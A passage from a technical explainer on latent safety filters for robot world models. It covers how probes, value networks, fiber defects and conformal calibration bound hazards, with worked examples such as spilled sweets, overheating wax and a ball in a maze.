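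This works because the embedding is an explicit, invertible formula. A sentence encoder is also a computable function, but nobody has a formula for "asks whether the chatbot is human" that Vehicle could compile. Vehicle could use the certificate for a box of embeddings in a larger proof, but that proof would have to assume that robot questions fall inside the box. The proof about the car also has unproved premises, such as the limit on the sensor's error, but an engineer can test that limit with a tape measure.

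## A robot's hazard classifier on the latent of a world model

The proof about the car in the cross-wind was possible because "off the road" can be defined by a distance in metres. Nobody has a formula like that for "about to spill a bag of sweets". Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a probe to recognise failures like this and computed which actions keep a robot away from them. They call the result a latent safety filter.

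### How a latent safety filter works

The filter starts from a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. Its encoder turns camera images into a latent, and its transition model predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. A probe trained on images that people have labeled then gives each latent a score ℓ(z), which is negative if the failure has already happened.

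By the time sweets are visible on the table, it is too late to act. The filter therefore also needs a value V(z), the lowest score that the robot will get from z onwards if it does its best to avoid failure:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), largest V(next latent) over all actions}

Suppose the robot is holding an open bag by its closed end. It can lift the bag slowly, which ends well, or jerk it, after which the sweets slide out whatever the robot does:

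| Latent | Situation | ℓ | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Holding the closed end | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | Bag lifted slowly, robot stops | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | Bag jerked, sweets sliding but still inside | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| D | Sweets on the table | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Nothing has spilled at C, so the probe's score there is still positive. But every action from C leads to D, so V(C) = min(0.4, −0.3) = −0.3. The better action from A leads to B, so V(A) = min(0.6, 0.5) = 0.5.

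While the robot is running, a person or another program proposes actions. For each one, the transition model predicts the next latent. If V is above a small threshold at that latent, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it takes the action from its safety policy. In the example, the filter allows the slow lift and blocks the jerk. Real latents have hundreds of numbers or more, too many to calculate V exactly, so V is another network, trained on futures generated by the world model.

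In a simulated driving task with a known exact solution, Nakamura and colleagues' filter kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting states using images and the car's heading. A filter that received the car's true position kept it safe for 246. They then trained a filter for a robot arm on 1,300 recordings of an open bag of Skittles. A policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle.

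The filter still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to Skittles bags, but that the transition model had only learned how Skittles bags move.

Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation lacks formal assurances because the world model, the probe and the value network can all be wrong. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an example of a world model error in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. The model's training data never showed a simulated car entering a certain forbidden region. For actions that drive the car into that region, the model predicted that the car would suddenly appear somewhere safe. A filter built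 on those predictions can therefore rate the actions as safe.

To solve this, they train several networks to predict the next latent and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure. In a simulated task with a stack of blocks, the robot failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with theirs. But 8% of runs with their filter ended in neither success nor failure, compared with 1% for the ordinary filter.

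### Hazards that the latent does not record

Disagreement between predictions doesn't help if the camera never captures the hazard. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) designed two cooking tasks in which an ordinary colour camera doesn't capture something that safety depends on.

In the first task, a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and has to lift it before the wax gets hotter than 72 °C. An infrared camera shows the temperature, while the colour camera at best shows that some wax has melted. The researchers trained one filter on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images. In 20 trials, the filter with both cameras always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter left it on the hotplate in 85% of trials.

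They also trained linear probes to detect overheating from each encoder's output. Balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases, was 63% with colour images and 99% with both cameras, where guessing gives 50%. The colour-image probe's overall accuracy was higher, at 87%, because most of the test cases were safe.

A simulated version of the task shows how a filter can avoid the states its probe labels as failures without avoiding the hazard. A vehicle heats up inside a hot region, but in colour images it looks burnt only after it leaves. The safety policy trained only on colour images learned to keep the vehicle inside, where it overheated without any image showing a failure. The policy trained with infrared images drove out of the region in time.

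The second task is to tilt an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice. The colour camera shows a spill clearly once it has happened, and a probe on its images was 99% accurate. But a full bottle looks the same as an empty one until the rice comes out. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that then caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, this happened only once.

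Kim and colleagues partly solved the wax problem by training a world model to predict infrared images from colour ones, so the robot needs no infrared camera during operation. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it intervened earlier than the filter with both cameras, and at more variable temperatures. The encoder's output contained no more information about overheating than before. The model had probably learned that lifting a pan cools it, which is enough for the filter to choose the right action but not to time it correctly.

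### Fibers

If two pans look the same at 60 °C and at 75 °C, the colour camera produces the same image for both, and the encoder produces the same latent. All the true states that lead to one latent form the fiber of that latent. When a fiber contains both a safe and an unsafe state, no function of the latent can be right about both:

- Let x be safe and x′ unsafe, and let both have the latent z.
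- Any function g of the latent gives the answer g(z) for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

The proof applies to every possible g, including a better probe, a value network or a monitor that checks the latent for problems. It also limits verification, because a certificate that the probe outputs "safe" throughout a ball around z also proves that the probe is wrong about x′.

Two states can share a latent because the sensors give the same readings for both, as with the pans, or because the encoder discards a difference that the sensors record. Another encoder can recover that difference only in the second case.

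Even a filter that uses the latent's full history may miss a hazard. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) simulated a cart that balances a pole while rolling along a track. The encoder kept the pole's angle and rate of rotation but not the cart's position. Two runs started with the same pole angle, but one cart was at rest in the centre and the other was moving, 1.5 metres to the side. The two runs had identical latents throughout, yet the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds.

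A given push on the cart moves the pole the same way wherever the cart is. A model of the latent can therefore predict the pole's motion perfectly without representing the hazard, and a monitor that checks for prediction errors will detect none.

### The fiber defect

A fiber whose states vary in safety is harmless if all of them are safe. To measure the variation, Mootz and colleagues use a function h(x) that gives the true safety of state x and is negative when x is unsafe. They pick one reference state on each fiber. The fiber defect D is the most that h falls below the reference state's value at any reachable state on the fiber, so a reachable state's true safety is at least the reference state's safety minus D.

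For the pan, suppose h = (72 − T)/20, where T is the wax temperature in °C. If the reference state is a pan at 62 °C, its safety is 0.5:

| Hottest reachable pan with the same latent | D | Guaranteed safety |
|---|---|---|
| 66 °C | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 76 °C | 0.7 | None (0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2) |

The choice of reference state does not affect the guarantee. If the hottest pan is the reference, D is zero, but the reference state's safety is 0.3 or −0.2.

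A certificate for a latent filter usually involves a barrier, a function of the latent that the filter keeps from falling below zero. Mootz and colleagues prove that true safety is at least the barrier's value minus D, provided that the barrier never exceeds the reference state's safety. (Errors in the predicted latents need a second margin, which they also calculate.)

In one of their examples, true safety is 0.5 − 0.5v, where v is a variable missing from the latent, and the barrier is 0.5 whatever the value of v. If friction-like damping keeps v at or below 0.8, D is 0.4 and true safety is at least 0.1. With weaker damping, v can reach 1, where true safety is zero. If v is unstable, it grows without limit, and they prove that no certificate based on the latent can exist.

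Computing D requires the true state and the function h, which together amount to the oracle. In a laboratory, an infrared camera could supply both for the pan. Nobody has an h for spilled sweets, which is why Nakamura and colleagues trained a probe.

Mootz and colleagues could estimate D because they used a simulator. They trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole, and required half of them to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent. The median estimate of D was 0.03 for the encoders with this requirement and 0.80 for the ordinary ones. After they subtracted both margins, a positive guarantee remained for 29 of the 30 encoders with the requirement and for none of the 29 ordinary ones that they could assess. The encoders with the requirement had a slightly larger average error in predicting the latent, so a low error did not indicate a better encoder.

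The estimates come from sampled states, so Mootz and colleagues treat them as a diagnosis rather than a certificate. Of the 60 encoders, 59 kept the cart on the track, so a missing guarantee does not mean unsafe behaviour.

### Conformal calibration

An engineer who can't compute D can still record how often the filter is wrong. Conformal calibration uses such a record to choose the filter's threshold, and it comes with a guarantee about future errors. Kim and colleagues applied it to the rice bottle:

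1. Train the world model and the probe, then leave them unchanged.
2. Record new hazards and label them by their outcome. Kim and colleagues recorded n = 50 spills.
3. For each one, compute the probability of a spill that the model predicted beforehand, and sort these from lowest to highest. The model was most wrong about the spills at the bottom of the list.
4. Choose an acceptable miss rate δ, multiply it by n + 1 and round down to get k. For δ = 0.12, this is 0.12 × 51 = 6.12, so k is 6.
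5. Use the k-th lowest probability as the threshold. The robot refuses any action with a predicted probability at or above it.

To see why this works, suppose that the next spill comes about in the same way as the 50 recorded ones. If all 51 are sorted together, the new one is equally likely to be in any of the 51 places. The filter misses it only if it is in one of the lowest six, which has a probability of 6/51, or 11.8%. (Ties can only lower this.)

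This argument does not assume that the model is good. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that such guarantees hold even if the model fits the data very badly and the sample is small. A bad model instead makes the filter refuse too many actions. If the predicted probabilities were random numbers, a filter with a 12% target would refuse about 88% of all actions, safe or not.

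The rice experiment shows this drawback. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with the touch sensor and 0.02 for the colour-only model, which had given many real spills a low probability. With a full bottle, both filters let the robot spill rice in 14% of 50 runs, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60% of pours and the colour-only filter allowed 18%.

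Conformal calibration bounds disagreement with labelled outcomes, which a certificate on the decision boundary cannot do because it does not depend on the labels. The conformal threshold depends on which recorded actions ended in a spill, and the guarantee limits the share of new spill-causing actions that the filter will accept. This share is taken over hazards alone, so the guarantee does not look better when hazards are rare, unlike the 1 − γ guarantee for the road-bend detector.

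The bound covers misses but not refusals of safe actions. What counts as a miss also depends on how the labels define a hazard. Kim and colleagues counted a spill only if more than five grains fell out, so an action that spills four grains does not count as a miss.

### A maze with a block missing from the latent

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, applied conformal calibration to a latent that did not encode one of the hazards. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The encoder receives two camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images show the block. An action consists of five pushes on the ball and counts as a hazard if the ball hits a wall or the block before it has braked to a stop.

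The researchers compared three latents. The planner's latent comes from a world model trained without safety labels. The jointly trained latent comes from the same kind of model, also trained to predict the labels. The safety latent comes from a separate encoder trained only on the labels. The researchers trained the same type of classifier on each latent and set its threshold using 598 recorded hazards and a target of 2%. Since 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, the threshold was the 11th lowest score.

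They also made 600 scene pairs. The two scenes in a pair have the same ball, velocity and action, but the block is in a different place, so the action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates the pair if it classifies both scenes correctly.

| Latent | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs separated | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30.2% |
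| Jointly trained | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 31.8% |
| Safety | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16.1% |

The first column matches the 2% target for all three latents, within sampling error, so it gives no reason to prefer one filter to another. The second column covers hazards that would not exist without the block. The filter on the planner's latent missed about five times as many of these as the filter on the safety latent.

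The planner's encoder had discarded the block, although it was visible in the images. The two latents in each pair were almost identical, and the filter always classified both scenes the same way. It refused both in 484 pairs and accepted both in 116, so it was wrong about exactly one scene in each pair, as the two-line proof requires. It can detect a block hazard only through other features that correlate with danger, such as the ball's speed, much as some object probes relied on backgrounds. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training made little difference.

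Mootz and colleagues also looked for a substitute for D that needs only labelled outcomes. They grouped similar latents and actions into cells and measured the overlap, which is the share of safe actions that are in a cell with a hazard. If a cell contains eight safe actions and one hazard, a filter that gives one answer per cell must refuse all nine to refuse the hazard. The overlap was 96 to 97% for the planner's latent and 44 to 46% for the safety latent.

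The overlap depends on the size of the cells. Doubling the number of cells for the latents lowered the figures to 84–86% and 37%. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any latent. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing latents at the same cell size, but it can't certify a latent.

The refusal rates also depend on the classifier. A classifier of the same type given the complete true state refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the one on the safety latent, even though the true state contains everything relevant. The results come from one maze and one world model, with a single training run for each of the first two latents. The scene pairs are stronger evidence than the refusal rates because the two scenes in each pair differ only in the block.

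### How an average hides a missed concept

A filter can miss 15% of block hazards and still meet a 2% target for its overall miss rate if most hazards involve walls. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 hazards involve a wall and 100 involve the block. If the filter misses 3 wall hazards and 15 block hazards, it misses 18 in total, or 1.8%.

The same thing happens outside robotics. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined predictions of how Alzheimer's disease progresses. The guarantee held at the stated rate on average, but less often for high-risk patients and more often for the easily predicted majority.

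Angelopoulos and colleagues show that separate thresholds solve this problem when there are a few known groups. In the maze, the engineer could calibrate once on wall hazards and once on block hazards. Because the kind of hazard isn't known in advance, she would apply the lower threshold to every action. The miss rate would then be at most 2% for each kind. With the planner's latent, the filter would refuse many more safe actions, because a block hazard and its safe counterpart get nearly the same score.

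She also needs enough examples of each kind of hazard. At a 2% target, k is zero with fewer than 49 recorded examples, and the method gives no usable threshold. Somebody also has to identify blocks as a separate kind of hazard and label them, because results for an unlabeled kind only appear as part of the overall average.

No method can avoid this by giving a separate guarantee for every possible input. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if inputs vary continuously and the method must work for any data distribution, its answers can be no more informative than those of a method that ignores the data.

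### When use differs from calibration

The ranking argument depends on the new hazard being equally likely to take any rank among the recorded ones. The formal condition is exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, as long as the engineer fixes the encoder and the probe before looking at the calibration data.

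A robot can easily violate this condition. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions, but a planner does not act randomly, so the 2% guarantee does not cover the planner's actions. They could only measure what happened:

| Filter | Goals reached | Episodes ending at a wall | Episodes ending at the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent | 39% | 1% | 3% |
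| Safety latent | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The filter on the planner's latent prevented most collisions with the block even though it couldn't detect the block. It probably prevented them by stopping the ball often, since 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal ended with neither a goal nor a collision.

New surroundings can also break the condition. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that predict from a robot policy's internal activations whether a run will fail. Thresholds set on ordinary runs became unreliable when the researchers added clutter, changed the lighting or reworded the instructions. Including altered runs in training and calibration raised the average F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54 for one policy on a real arm, but flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73. For another policy, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for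 flagging every run.

The filter changes the data, because a robot that refuses some actions ends up in different situations. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) points out that a new threshold therefore requires fresh calibration or some other bound. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a safety margin to the old threshold, based on an assumed limit on how much the scores can change from one policy to the next. People's reactions to the robot can also shift the data, which *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation of its guarantee.

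*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes adjusting the filter while the robot is running, making it more cautious when the predicted latents differ from those the encoder then produces. This should help with an unfamiliar bag of sweets, whose movements the world model predicts badly. It can't help with the cart and pole, where the predictions can be perfect even though the latent omits the hazard.

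Calibration data also determine which errors a guarantee can cover. Seo and colleagues used conformal calibration to decide when their networks disagree too much. They had no recorded examples of unfamiliar situations, so they calibrated on familiar ones. The resulting guarantee limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar hazard. Seo and colleagues therefore describe it as an assurance about one component, not the whole system.

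The most direct way to deal with the filter's effect on the data is to test the finished system. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) runs the robot with its final filter from randomly drawn starting states and counts the runs that fail. By its formula, 300 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe. The engineer has to repeat the test whenever she changes the filter or the starting conditions. She also needs a person or an instrument that can detect the failure, and for the wax a colour camera would not be enough.
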